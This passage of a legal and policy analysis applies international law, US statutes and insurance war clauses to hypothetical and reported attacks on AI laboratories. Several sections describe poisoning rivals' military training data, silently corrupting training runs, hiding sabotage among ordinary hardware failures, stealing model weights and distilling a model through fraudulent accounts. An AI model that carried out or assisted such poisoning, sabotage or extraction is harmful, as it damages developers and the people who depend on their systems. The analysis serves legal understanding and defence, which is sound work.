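If the laboratory had rented the chips in State C, the physical damage would have occurred there, and State C might have the stronger claim to be the victim. Most of the Tallinn experts accepted that spillover from an operation against one state can amount to an armed attack on another.

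The fire is a use of force on any view. It resembles New Zealand's example of an armed attack, in which a cyber operation disables a nuclear reactor's cooling and causes serious damage and loss of life, but the fire is far smaller in scale. The experts would count all reasonably foreseeable consequences, and a fire is foreseeable when someone turns off both the cooling and the safety shutdown. Whether State A must have intended the deaths is disputed. State A could still argue that two deaths are closer to a frontier incident than to an armed attack. Even if State A lost that argument, State B could respond with force only if necessary to stop the attack or prevent another.

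### Should broken chips count for more than a ruined training run?

In this example, the law treats the loss of the chips as the graver act, even though the ruined training run costs the laboratory 20 million dollars more and sets it back three months. The laboratory could move its work to other machines after losing its oldest chips, but it discovers the corruption only when the run is over. The mismatch between the legal and financial rankings depends partly on the invented chip price. If the chips were new and cost 30,000 dollars each, the laboratory would lose 600 million dollars, and the two rankings would match. But under the strict view, the training run would be classified the same way even if it had cost a billion dollars.

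*Deterring Attacks on Big Data*, a 2023 essay from the University of Virginia's law school, asks why wiping out vast wealth stored in the cloud should not be grounds for war if a slight armed incursion would be. The same question applies to attacks on AI developers. States say that an operation's effects matter and its means do not, and a laboratory might well prefer losing its chips to losing its models. A rule that attaches less blame to the more damaging operation also gives a well-advised saboteur a reason to choose it.

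One answer is that the law on the use of force has never ranked acts by the financial loss they cause. State A would not be using force if it refused to sell the laboratory any more chips, even though this might harm the laboratory more than either operation. Physical damage also has the advantage that outsiders can check it. But training runs sometimes fail because of ordinary mistakes, and if a government could claim to be the victim of force whenever an expensive model turned out badly, it would have a pretext for war that other states could hardly disprove.

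These are good reasons for not treating the ruined run as an armed attack. As a middle course, the essay suggests that a state whose data has become inaccessible or unusable may respond in kind but not with armed force. That would rule out a missile strike over a failed training run, but it would be of little use to State B if State A had no comparable AI project to disrupt.

The ranking is less convincing for the lower threshold. Under the majority view, states could condemn State A's ruining of the run as a use of force without giving State B a right to respond with force. They could therefore define force broadly and still keep the threshold for armed attack high. The United States cannot do this as easily, because on its view a broader definition of force also broadens the right of self-defence. It therefore has more reason than other states to require physical damage before calling an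 operation a use of force.

The hardest case for the strict view, which requires physical damage, is a model that State B intends to use in its air defences. If State A corrupts the training run, the damage comes only months later, when the defences fail to stop a missile. France's position would allow State B to call this a use of force as soon as it discovered the corruption. Under the strict view, State B would have to wait until a missile got through, or show that the damage was imminent.

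## Does calling something an act of war change anything?

The UN Charter doesn't use the phrase "act of war", though politicians often apply it to serious hacks. Before 1945, war was a legal condition that a state could create by declaring it, and an act of war gave the victim grounds to declare war. Governments learned to avoid the word. When Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, it called the fighting an "incident", partly because it had signed a 1928 treaty renouncing war. The Charter's drafters instead based its rules on "use of force" and "armed attack", which apply whatever a government calls the fighting.

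After North Korean hackers wrecked computers at Sony Pictures in 2014, President Obama called the attack "cyber vandalism", not an act of war. Senator John McCain called it a new form of warfare. Neither label changed the options the United States had under international law. But similar labels affect whether allies help, which American officials must approve an operation, and whether an insurer pays.

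### NATO's Article 5

Under Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, an armed attack on one ally "in Europe or North America" counts as an attack on all of them. Each ally must then assist the victim by taking "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force" (quoted in *From Armed Attack to Cyber Attack*, 2018). An ally could meet this duty by sending troops or by sending engineers to rebuild a network. The allies have invoked the article only once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

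The geographical limit matters because American companies run many data centres abroad. Article 5 did not cover Amazon's facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, which Iranian drones struck in March 2026.

NATO's leaders first said in 2014 that a cyberattack could lead them to invoke Article 5. In 2016 they said the same of hybrid attacks, which combine methods such as sabotage, hacking and disinformation. The title of Digital Watch's report on the 2021 Brussels summit, *Cyberattacks now can invoke Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty*, is therefore misleading. At that summit the leaders added that a series of smaller operations might count together, and they repeated this at Vilnius in 2023. A commentary in Defense One (2021) welcomed the change because NATO would no longer look only for a single cyberattack equivalent to a conventional one.

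The allies have never said how much damage is enough. They decide case by case in the North Atlantic Council, where all 32 governments must agree. When a NATO official repeated the policy to Reuters after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Mark Laity, a former communications head at NATO's military headquarters, called it a significant moment but said it was harder to judge how significant. The vagueness is useful to the allies because an adversary cannot plan an operation to fall just below a published threshold, and the allies can decline to act without breaking a promise.

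Albania's experience shows how political the decision is. In July 2022, hackers whom Albania and its allies linked to Iran disrupted the government's online services. The prime minister, Edi Rama, later said he had considered invoking Article 5 but decided against it. Albania broke off diplomatic relations with Iran instead.

Invoking Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty would not by itself make a military response lawful. The treaty bases collective defence on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, so there would still have to be an armed attack in the Charter's sense. The allies have some influence over what counts as one, since 32 governments calling a cyber operation an armed attack would set a weighty precedent.

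At their summit in Ankara in July 2026, NATO leaders said they were "adopting powerful AI models" and developing a shared "warfighting cloud", according to Interfax-Ukraine's *NATO allies reaffirm commitment to Article 5 of Washington Treaty*. Sabotaging a company that supplied such a model could weaken several allies at once. That would give them more reason to respond together, but they would still have to explain how a corrupted file amounted to an armed attack.

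### Covert action, military activity and hostilities in American law

One American statute does define "act of war", but it does so to stop people from using terrorism law to sue over injuries from armed conflicts. When the US government plans an operation, other categories determine who must approve it and what Congress must be told. These categories can overlap. Bombing a data centre, for example, would count as a traditional military activity and, in most circumstances, also as hostilities.

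| Category | Example | Approval | What Congress learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert action | An intelligence agency secretly plants poisoned data in a foreign laboratory | A written finding by the president | The intelligence committees normally hear beforehand |
| Traditional military activity | Military hackers corrupt an enemy's targeting model under an approved war plan | The president or the defence secretary | The defence committees hear within 48 hours if the cyber operation is sensitive |
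| Hostilities | American aircraft bomb a data centre | The president, but Congress must authorise fighting that lasts beyond 60 days | Congress receives a report within 48 hours |

Title 50 of the US Code defines covert action as activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad when the government intends to hide its role. The definition excludes traditional military activities. This exception was hard to apply to hacking because armed forces usually want to hide their role in a hack. In 2018 Congress removed much of the doubt by classing many secret military cyber operations as traditional military activities, including those that are part of a plan approved in anticipation of hostilities.

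Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, applies these rules to AI in *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025). He proposes that the United States secretly corrupt the data on which rivals such as China and Russia train military models, so that a drone, for instance, would mistake American vehicles for something else. He argues that this fits the definition of covert action because it would degrade a foreign military while hiding the American role. The president would sign a finding and notify Congress. An intelligence agency would then lead the operation, with technical support and AI expertise from the Defense Department. Conti cites the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden as a precedent for this division of labour. He thinks recruiting an engineer inside the rival's project would be the method most likely to succeed, but also the riskiest.

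Conti's argument from the statute is sound but incomplete, because he does not discuss the exemption for traditional military activities. Under that exemption, military commanders who poisoned a model as part of a plan for an expected war might not need a presidential finding. Conti also relies on a Defense Department manual on intelligence activities, which is weaker support. He concedes that the manual does not define specific cyber techniques, and permission to gain access to foreign technology does not obviously include permission to corrupt it.

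A finding determines only whether the operation is lawful under American law. The statute bars a finding from authorising a breach of the Constitution or American legislation, but doesn't mention international law. A properly authorised poisoning could therefore still violate another state's sovereignty. Conti recommends choosing military targets and limiting civilian harm even in peacetime, but he presents this as good policy, not a legal duty.

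Samuel White (2026), in *Year Ahead 2026*, warns that poisoned data rarely stays in one military system because civilian and military users share and reuse datasets. Text planted on the open web for a Chinese developer could also end up in an American chatbot. The statute forbids covert action "intended to influence" American politics or public opinion, so accidental contamination would probably not breach it.

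"Hostilities" is the category closest to war. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a president who sends forces into hostilities without Congress's authorisation must normally withdraw them after 60 days. The resolution does not define the term. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air campaign in Libya did not amount to hostilities, partly because American forces faced little danger. On that reasoning, a military hacker in Maryland who erases a foreign laboratory's model weights is not engaged in hostilities, even if the laboratory suffers heavy losses.

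The government may also hire private companies. A 2026 memo supports using them for offensive cyber operations, which one commentator quoted by Defense One (2026) called "privateering". If a company acting under the government's control poisoned data, the operation would still be the government's, so hiring a contractor would probably not avoid the need for a finding.

### How insurers exclude war

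Insurers have excluded war from ordinary policies for centuries because they struggle to price it. They can pay for a factory fire out of the premiums of customers whose factories didn't burn, but a war can ruin thousands of customers at once. An insurer that refuses a claim because of an exclusion generally has to prove that the exclusion applies.

The NotPetya malware tested these exclusions in June 2017. The attackers hid it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software used by the American drug company Merck. It infected about 10,000 of Merck's computers within 90 seconds and eventually more than 40,000. Merck claimed $1.4 billion, according to *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance* (2026), by the law firm Simmons & Simmons. The American and British governments blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

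Merck's property policies excluded damage from "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government or its agents. The insurers argued that "hostile" covered anything a government did out of ill will. In *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023), New Jersey's Appellate Division disagreed and upheld the trial court's decision for Merck. It held that the exclusion required military action and did not cover a cyberattack on a civilian software company, whoever was behind it. The trial judge had criticised the insurers for leaving the wording almost unchanged for years, although they knew that states carried out cyberattacks.

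A group of international lawyers had urged the court to follow the established legal meaning of "war" and "hostilities", which they said was armed force between rival states. The judges relied mainly on the policy's ordinary meaning and on older insurance cases. In 1953 a New Jersey court had treated the Korean War as a war even though Congress never declared it. Another American court had applied an exclusion to a milk-processing plant near Saigon that burned down when a military flare drifted onto it. The same reasoning would probably apply to a data centre that a stray drone set on fire.

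The judges declined to say which cyberattacks the exclusion might cover, and the remaining insurers settled before New Jersey's Supreme Court could rule. The law firm Simmons & Simmons thinks an English court might decide differently, partly because insurers have since revised their policy wordings to address cyber risks.

### The Lloyd's clauses

In 2022, Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where many insurers sell cover, set minimum exclusions for its members' standalone cyber policies, starting in March 2023. The policies had to exclude losses from war and from state-backed cyberattacks that significantly impair a state's security or ability to function.

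The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the Lloyd's market, had already published model clauses. Its *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4* (2021) singled out retaliation between seven named countries, including China, Russia and the United States. It also allowed insurers to withhold payment while they waited for a government to say who was responsible. The association removed both provisions from the January 2023 version, *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4* (2023). Under that clause, the insurer and the customer consider whatever reasonable evidence they have, which may include a government's official attribution.

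The new clause excludes war, cyber operations that form part of a war or immediate preparation for one, and cyber operations with a "major detrimental impact" on a state's essential services, security or defence. Under the last of these exclusions, computers outside the affected state remain covered. A stricter alternative, *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1* (2023), excludes every cyber operation by a state, whether or not it does serious harm.

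Both 2023 clauses include copying information in their definition of a cyber operation. The 2021 version of No. 4 covered disrupting, manipulating or destroying information, but not copying it. The reinsurer Munich Re's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion* (2023) has a similar list that also omits copying. If an AI developer's weights are stolen, whether the exclusion covers copying could determine whether the insurer pays.

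Cover under some insurance policies depends on how the victim's government reacts. *State backed cyber attack wordings* (Turk, 2024) describes seven types of clause that Lloyd's recognises. In one type that Lloyd's still allows, the exclusion for especially damaging cyberattacks applies only if the attack causes broad damage to infrastructure and a state responds with force. A government that retaliated with missiles could therefore help trigger the exclusion and leave its own companies without cover.

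### A stolen model and an unpaid claim

In the earlier imaginary example, State A's intelligence service copies the weights of a laboratory in State B. On the prevailing view, this is not even a use of force. If the laboratory then spends $30 million on investigators, lawyers and customers' claims, its cyber policy would normally cover all of it.

If the policy contains the stricter No. 1 clause and the insurer proves that State A was responsible, the insurer pays nothing. The clause classifies the theft as a "cyber operation", not as "war", but the same exclusion would apply if State A had invaded. The insurer can therefore treat the theft like an act of war, although State B has no right to use force in return.

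Under the No. 4 clause, the insurer would probably have to pay unless the theft seriously harmed State B's security or defence. The laboratory therefore has an interest in playing down the incident. If State B's president called the theft a devastating blow to national security, the insurer could cite the speech as evidence. Simmons & Simmons notes that nobody has yet tested how serious or lasting such harm must be.

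If State A silently ruined a training run, the laboratory might recover its losses even though the chips still worked, provided its policy had the same wording as Merck's, which counted the "distortion or corruption of any computer data" as physical damage. States still disagree about whether the law on the use of force should treat corrupted data this way, but two companies can settle the question between themselves by contract. If State A instead caused a fire by disabling the cooling, the laboratory might claim on its property insurance, but property policies often exclude physical damage from cyber incidents.

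### Who pays for the damaged data centres in the Gulf?

A war exclusion is much easier to apply to a drone strike. Standard commercial policies typically exclude war damage, according to Hindustan Times' *Insurance That Covered Terror, Not War, Leaves Companies Rushing for Cover*. Many businesses in the Gulf had dropped their separate war cover in recent years to save money. A luxury hotel in Dubai that caught fire early in the war had insurance against terrorism and sabotage but not war. By the war's second month, war cover for Gulf property typically cost 6% to 8% of the property's value, or $60 million to $80 million for a data centre worth $1 billion.

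The exclusion can also affect companies far from the fighting. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) reports that many firms with little business in the Middle East discovered that their cloud services ran through the damaged facilities. If such a firm's cyber policy contains either of the 2023 clauses, its insurer could refuse to pay because the loss arose indirectly from a war. The No. 4 clause's exception for computers outside the affected state would not help, because it does not apply to the exclusion for war itself.

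A cloud company may also have to refund its customers. Abuwasel points to a 2017 case in which Dubai's courts ruled against an aviation company that cancelled a charter flight when the war in Yemen closed Saudi airspace. The courts held that the company had promised a result, and that it should have foreseen disruption because it signed the contract during the war. That reasoning would be weaker for cloud contracts signed before the 2026 war. The cloud company also can't expect much compensation from the attacker. In 1923 an arbitral tribunal denied compensation to a British telegraph company whose cables the US Navy had cut during the Spanish-American War.

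The losses are still growing. *Amazon's AWS Facilities in Bahrain, UAE Still Not Restored From Iran War* (Dalatey, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Amazon still could not restore access to its Bahrain facility or to one of its three data-hosting zones in the Emirates. *The data center risk that rarely triggers a damage-based policy* (Wood, 2026) found that three financial regulators had each given a different answer on data-centre outages, and that none of the answers settled who pays.

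No lawsuit over a war exclusion and a damaged data centre appears to be public yet. The insurance broker Howden counted 14 major lawsuits and arbitrations involving data centres in the first half of 2026, up from four in 2021, according to Világgazdaság's *Ripityára lőhetik a háborús övezetben rejtegetett amerikai adatközpontokat* (2026). Half were about noise. Disputes over the Gulf strikes may still be at an early stage, and insurers and their customers often settle them in confidential arbitration.

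## What law applies below the use of force, and how may the victim respond?

A government that wants to respond to an attack with steps that would otherwise be unlawful normally has to show that another state broke international law. Most known operations against AI companies have involved copied files, stolen passwords or misused access, which hardly anyone would call a use of force. The victim's government must therefore usually rely on either the rule requiring respect for sovereignty or the ban on intervention.

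### Does an intrusion breach sovereignty?

In a 2013 UN report, government experts accepted that sovereignty and the "principles that flow from sovereignty" apply to states' use of computer networks, as UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, recounts. Their agreement did not settle whether a state breaks international law merely by entering another state's networks without permission.

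Most governments that have since taken a position treat sovereignty as a rule that an intrusion can break. Finland says that a breach "amounts to an internationally wrongful act", according to CCDCOE. Norway agrees but would judge each case by the nature of the operation, the scale of the intrusion and its consequences.

The UK's *Application of international law to states’ conduct in cyberspace* (2021) calls sovereignty a fundamental concept but argues that any prohibition must be "clearly established" in a treaty or in custom, meaning general practice that states accept as law. The government sees no such prohibition for cyber operations beyond the ban on intervention. The US Defense Department's top lawyer took a similar position in 2017, although Chatham House, a British think tank, notes that other American officials' statements are in tension with it.

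Older case law favours the majority. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the International Court of Justice held that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping mines from Albanian waters, although the sweep did Albania no material harm. Britain could reply that its warships physically entered those waters, whereas a hacker acts remotely. Israel made a related argument at the UN in July 2026, saying that states should not presume that rules developed for physical domains apply in the same way to networks, where data can cross several countries in an instant.

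States that accept the rule still disagree about how much harm amounts to a breach. The African Union sets no minimum, so it considers any unauthorised entry by another state unlawful. The Czech Republic's list of violations, which CCDCOE reproduces, includes disrupting infrastructure "with a significant impact on national security, economy, public health or environment". Costa Rica told the UN in July 2026 that loss of functionality can also matter. ComplexDiscovery reports that most NATO members would probably regard substantial harm as a breach and negligible harm as lawful, and would decide anything in between case by case.

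In the earlier example of State A's intrusion into a laboratory in State B, nearly every state that accepts the rule would find a breach if the intruders burnt out the chips or started a fire. If they silently ruined the training run, the African Union would still find a breach, but the Czech test is harder to meet. The run's cost is tiny compared with State B's economy, so State B would have to show that the run mattered to national security or the wider economy.

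The British position leaves Britain freer to enter other states' networks, but it also limits Britain's options as a victim. If State A ruined a British laboratory's training run without coercing the government, Britain could not cite a breach of sovereignty to justify countermeasures. Wheatley (2023), in *Election hacking, the rule of sovereignty, and deductive reasoning*, reports that states that support the rule of sovereignty prefer it to the ban on intervention because they do not have to prove coercion.

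### Can sabotaging a private laboratory be intervention?

In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice said that a state may decide certain matters for itself, such as its foreign policy and its choice of a "political, economic, social and cultural system". The Court called coercion in such matters the "very essence" of prohibited intervention.

A government seems free to decide for itself whether to have a national AI programme. Whether to subsidise chip factories, build a public computing centre or keep out foreign suppliers is a question of economic policy. But if State B had promised other states in a treaty not to train models above a certain size, it would no longer be free to decide that question alone.

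A private laboratory's decision to train a chatbot is different because it is the company's, not the state's. State B's freedom to choose its economic system does not guarantee any particular company's success. The connection to the state is closer if the government commissioned the model, and closest if the laboratory is the main contractor for a national programme. The Lieber Institute post by Corn and Jensen makes a similar distinction for poisoned data, where private ownership may affect whether the matter is reserved to the state but has little bearing on whether the act is coercive.

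Lawyers disagree about what coercion means. On the narrower view, the act must push the victim state towards a decision that it would not otherwise make. On the broader view, an act is coercive if it deprives the state of control over a reserved matter, even if nobody is trying to change the state's decisions.

Suppose State A ruins the training run and threatens to ruin the next one unless State B lifts its export controls on chips. That is coercive on either view, and export policy is for State B to decide. The laboratory's private ownership does not matter, because State A is using the company to pressure the government.

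Secret sabotage is harder to classify. If State B thinks the run failed by itself, it feels no pressure to do anything, so the narrower view suggests there was no coercion. But election manipulation, the example of intervention that governments cite most, is also often secret. The UK government lists manipulating another state's electoral system to alter the results, and a state that did this would be unlikely to announce it or make demands. Secrecy therefore can't rule out coercion in every case.

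The election example is only partly comparable. A foreign service that changes the result of an election takes over a choice that belongs to the voters, whereas State B can still pursue whatever AI policy it likes after a commercial model is ruined. State B would have a better case if State A secretly spoiled every training run in State B's national programme for years. On the broader view, State A would then have taken away the government's ability to carry out its policy, though State B would probably still lose on the narrower view.

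Governments know that this question is open. According to the UN's *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), New Zealand said that states agree in condemning coercive cyber operations, but that the threshold for coercion is "less settled". Switzerland, speaking for thirty-three states, put sovereignty and intervention first among the topics they want the UN to discuss.

### What may the victim do?

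The possible responses differ in whether the victim must show that another state broke the law, and whether it must know which one.

| Response | Must a state have broken the law? | Must the victim identify it? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retorsion | No | Not as a matter of law | Each step must be lawful in itself |
| Countermeasures by the victim | Yes | Yes | No force, and only to make the wrongdoer comply |
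| Countermeasures by other states | Yes | Yes | States dispute whether they are lawful |
| Necessity | No | No | Grave and imminent danger, and no other way to avert it |

Retorsion is the easiest response to justify. State B could expel diplomats, refuse visas to State A's researchers or stop its own companies from selling chips to State A, unless it had promised otherwise in a treaty. If a trade agreement covers the chips, State B would have to rely on an exception in the agreement, such as one for national security, or justify the ban as a countermeasure.

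State B needs no proof to do these things, but it still has to choose a target. According to Chatham House, the United Kingdom imposed sanctions in July 2025 on 18 officers and three units of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, partly for cyber operations. The EU can impose similar sanctions, but its members have struggled to agree on using them. Such sanctions may also be a weak deterrent, because a travel ban on a few officers is minor compared with the billion dollars State A might save by copying a model.

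### Countermeasures step by step

To take countermeasures for the ruined training run, State B must first identify a breach of international law. Most states could argue that State A violated State B's sovereignty, while Britain would look for a prohibited intervention. State A's work on a better model is not enough. Corn and Jensen concluded that in most cases the United States could not justify sabotaging Chinese AI research as a countermeasure, because the research itself does not amount to intervention.

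State B must then attribute the operation to State A. It does not need a court to approve this finding first, but it bears the risk of being wrong. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, which lawyers treat as the main guide to these rules, State B must also call on State A to comply. Except in urgent cases, it must announce its countermeasures and offer to negotiate. The British government says the law does not always require prior notice, because a warning could expose secret capabilities and make the countermeasures useless.

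The measure must not involve force, must be proportionate to the injury, and must aim to make State A meet its obligations, not to punish it. The measure need not resemble the original wrong, so State B could suspend State A's landing rights under an aviation treaty, or block the servers from which State A's intelligence service runs its intrusions. As far as possible, State B should choose a measure it can reverse. Locking State A's files and offering to hand over the key would be easier to defend than erasing them.

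These conditions make it hard to justify retaliation in kind. If State B secretly corrupted one of State A's training runs in retaliation, State A might blame its own engineers. The corruption would not induce State A to do anything, because State A would not know it was under pressure. State B could prepare in secret, but State A would have to notice the result and understand what it had to do to end it.

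State B may also discover State A's operation only after it has ended. State B can still use countermeasures to press State A to pay compensation, and perhaps to delete any files it stole. The UK government says that several brief operations may together amount to a breach that justifies a response. Once State A has stopped and made good the damage, State B must end its countermeasures.

International law allows only State B, not the laboratory, to take countermeasures. If the laboratory's engineers broke into State A's servers on their own initiative, they could face prosecution for hacking.

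### Can allies join in?

A state with few hackers of its own may want a stronger ally to respond for it. In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice said that only the victims of Nicaragua's alleged wrongs could have taken proportionate countermeasures, not the United States on their behalf. The ruling is a less conclusive precedent than it appears, because the United States had used force and the Court found that the supposed victims had not asked for its help.

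In 2019, Estonia's president reopened the question of whether uninjured states may take countermeasures in support of a victim, arguing that they should be able to. By June 2025, 33 states had published national positions on international law in cyberspace, but Delerue's *States' Discourse on Third-Party and Collective Countermeasures in Cyberspace* found that only 11 of them discussed such countermeasures. Six clearly supported some form of them. France and Canada said that current law does not allow countermeasures on another state's behalf.

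Delerue warns that governments often confuse two justifications for a response by states other than the victim. The first depends on which rule the wrongdoer broke. Poland, for example, would let any state respond to breaches of the most fundamental rules, such as the ban on aggression. The second, which Estonia, Ireland and Costa Rica accept, depends on a request from the victim. A ruined training run would probably fit only the second justification, because State A owes its duty not to intrude on State B only to State B.

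Strasberg and Gherezghiher (2025), in *Police Your Own*, argue that the present law encourages exaggeration, because a weak victim has a reason to describe sabotage as an armed attack if allies may intervene only in collective self-defence. That danger is real, but joint countermeasures would also be risky, since a mistaken accusation could involve several states in unlawful acts. Dias (2024), in *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace*, supports a less drastic option, concluding that uninjured states may assist a victim's own countermeasures if their help is otherwise lawful. An ally could lend State B engineers to trace the intruders' servers.

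### Necessity when nobody knows who is responsible

In 1967 the British government bombed the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian-registered tanker that had run aground outside British waters and was leaking oil towards the coast. Liberia had not wronged Britain. The International Law Commission later cited the bombing as an example of necessity, which can excuse a state for breaking an obligation even towards an innocent state.

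The conditions are strict. The state must face a grave and imminent danger to an essential interest and have no other way to avert it. It must not have contributed to the danger, and its response must not seriously harm another state's essential interests.

Suppose unknown intruders use rented servers in State C to tamper with a model that State B's hospitals rely on to set drug doses. If State C's authorities do not answer and the hospitals cannot safely disconnect the model, State B could plead necessity for breaking into the servers and shutting them down. State B would not need to know whether the intruders were spies or criminals.

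State B could hardly make the same plea of necessity for the ruined training run. The damage is already done, a commercial model is unlikely to be an essential interest, and the laboratory can protect its next run by disconnecting the affected machines. A state that cannot identify its attacker can therefore rely on necessity only in emergencies.

### Was it sabotage at all?

Large training runs fail so often that a victim may never suspect an attack. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 chips, or about one every three hours. Meta traced about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults.

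A saboteur could easily hide a few extra stoppages among ordinary failures. If those failures occurred independently and at random, the count in a period with 419 expected failures would typically vary by about 20 either way (the square root of 419), so 20 more caused by an attacker would barely stand out.

But the attacker would gain almost nothing. Meta's run was training productively for over 90% of the period, so the stoppages took up less than 130 hours in all, or about 17 minutes each. Twenty more like them would delay the model by less than six hours. To do serious harm, the saboteur would have to stop the run often enough to attract attention, or corrupt the model without stopping it.

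Corruption that triggers no error can also be accidental. Meta attributed six of the interruptions to silent data corruption, in which a chip gives wrong results without reporting an error. Engineers who suspect this can rerun the same steps from an earlier saved copy on different machines. If the problem disappears, a faulty chip was the likely cause. If it returns, they can compare the code and data with the versions they approved. An unexplained change made with a stolen password would be good evidence of sabotage, though the same change from an employee's own account might be a mistake.

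Finding the person who carried out an attack may not reveal which state was behind it. Dawn reports that a Dutch mole posing as a mechanic planted the code at Natanz. An investigator who caught him might have blamed the Netherlands for an operation that Dawn attributes to the United States and Israel.

These doubts compound. Suppose that State B's engineers are 80% sure that someone sabotaged the run, and its intelligence service is 80% sure that, if so, State A did it. The chance that State A sabotaged the run is then only 64%. According to CCDCOE, international courts tend to require "clear and convincing evidence", which means showing that a claim is substantially more likely than not. State B probably could not meet that standard. If it took countermeasures and turned out to be wrong, it could itself be responsible for an unlawful act. It could still expel diplomats, which is one reason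 governments so often choose retorsion.

The British government's view is that a state that accuses another does not have to publish its evidence. Publishing it might reveal how the state's intelligence service works, but if the evidence stays secret, other states have to take the accusation on trust. At the UN in July 2026, Russia called for a norm that would require accusers to provide evidence, and Cuba complained that no impartial international body determines where cyber incidents come from. Russia would have an interest in such a norm, since Western governments often accuse it, but it is still reasonable to object to taking accusations on trust.

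These exchanges took place in the Global Mechanism, a permanent UN forum on the security of computer networks that held its first substantive session that month. The preceding working group had noted the need to secure AI systems and their training data, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, but it created no binding rule. Russia, China and Iran want a new treaty, while the EU says that existing law is adequate. The forum's thematic groups will first meet on 7–11 December 2026. They could work through a case of suspected sabotage at an AI laboratory, but EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* says that the groups have no authority to decide anything and that the forum decides by consensus. Any state that expects to be accused can therefore block a common standard of proof.

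## Is stealing or copying a model espionage?

If State A's intelligence service secretly copied a model from a laboratory in State B, almost anyone would call it espionage. In peacetime, that would give State B little legal basis for a complaint, because no treaty forbids states to spy on one another. Most states spy on others and make it a crime for foreigners to spy on them. The special rules on captured spies apply only in wartime.

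### When the method is unlawful

*Tallinn Manual 2.0* sets out the prevailing view in Rule 32. Cyber espionage "does not per se violate international law" (quoted in CCDCOE's *Peacetime cyber espionage*), but the method used might. If State A's hackers start a fire by overloading a server while copying its files, State A is responsible for the fire even though it only wanted the files.

Most of the experts held that espionage does not excuse operations that would otherwise be unlawful, but a minority thought it excuses some of them. A few also argued that some thefts, such as stealing nuclear launch codes, could harm the victim so severely that they breached sovereignty whatever the method. Most of the others replied that severity is irrelevant if the method is lawful.

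Paul Ney, then the US Defense Department's top lawyer, defended the general rule in 2020. He relied partly on the many known cases of states spying, and he applied the rule even to espionage involving "some degree of physical or virtual intrusion into foreign territory". In 2021 the United States accepted that some remote operations below the level of prohibited intervention could be unlawful, but still rejected any absolute ban. The United States would therefore struggle to argue that a rival broke international law merely by copying an American model.

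### Promises about commercial secrets

The United States has long tried to separate spying for governments from stealing for companies. In September 2015 it agreed with China that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of intellectual property to give its companies a competitive advantage. The G20 countries endorsed the same principle two months later.

These commitments are political, so breaking them does not in itself breach international law. According to CCDCOE, the prevailing opinion is that no legal ban on economic cyber espionage has developed since, although Buchan has argued that one has. States also disagree about whether TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, protects trade secrets against foreign spies.

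The 2015 pledge covers only theft meant to help businesses. If State A's army copied a model to plan its own cyber operations, State A could therefore say that it had kept the pledge. The same weights could later help State A's companies, but to show a breach, State B would have to prove that State A intended this when it copied the model.

Criminal law is much stricter, but it applies to the thief, not the state. In the United States, stealing a trade secret carries up to 10 years in prison per count. Economic espionage carries up to 15 years, but requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. The laboratory might also try to sue State A. States are usually immune from foreign courts for acts of government, but some lawyers argue that stealing intellectual property is more like commercial activity, which immunity does not cover.

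### Taking the weights

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a connection of one gigabit per second could carry in a little over two hours. A careful thief would probably go more slowly to avoid notice. On the majority view in the Tallinn Manual, the theft is espionage however long it takes and however valuable the model is. State B's best argument would be that the intrusion itself violated its sovereignty, but only some states would accept that.

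In 2025 and 2026, no government seems to have publicly accused another of stealing a leading developer's weights. Accusations in those years mostly concerned distillation (training one model on another's answers) and employees who took other secrets.

### Copying a model by asking it questions

Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its model Claude without permission. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or only about 700 per account, which helps to explain why such traffic is hard to spot. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at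 once.

In some of the questions, the distillers asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer. This gave them examples of how to solve problems as well as the solutions. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic made the attribution itself, using internet addresses, payment methods and account data that outsiders cannot check. It also has a stake, since it competes with these developers and cites distillation as a reason for keeping American controls on chip exports. OpenAI has also accused DeepSeek, telling members of Congress in a letter about "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models" (Defense One, 2026). Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the improvements in its later Kimi K3 model, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas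 computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favours sanctions, concedes that the public record does not show how much any of these developers depends on distillation.

Distillation would be an unusual form of espionage even if every accusation were true, because the distiller never enters the developer's private systems and collects only answers that the developer sells to customers. Opening accounts under false names breaks the terms of service and may be fraud. It could also support a claim for theft of trade secrets, because American law allows people to work out a secret by studying a product but not to obtain it through misrepresentation. The claim would be stronger for information that the developer hides from its customers. OpenAI said that it had stopped an effort to extract its models' protected reasoning, and linked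 part of it to people associated with Moonshot.

The international rules on espionage concern states, but the alleged distillers are companies. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, found that Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but general encouragement is not enough to attribute the companies' acts to China.

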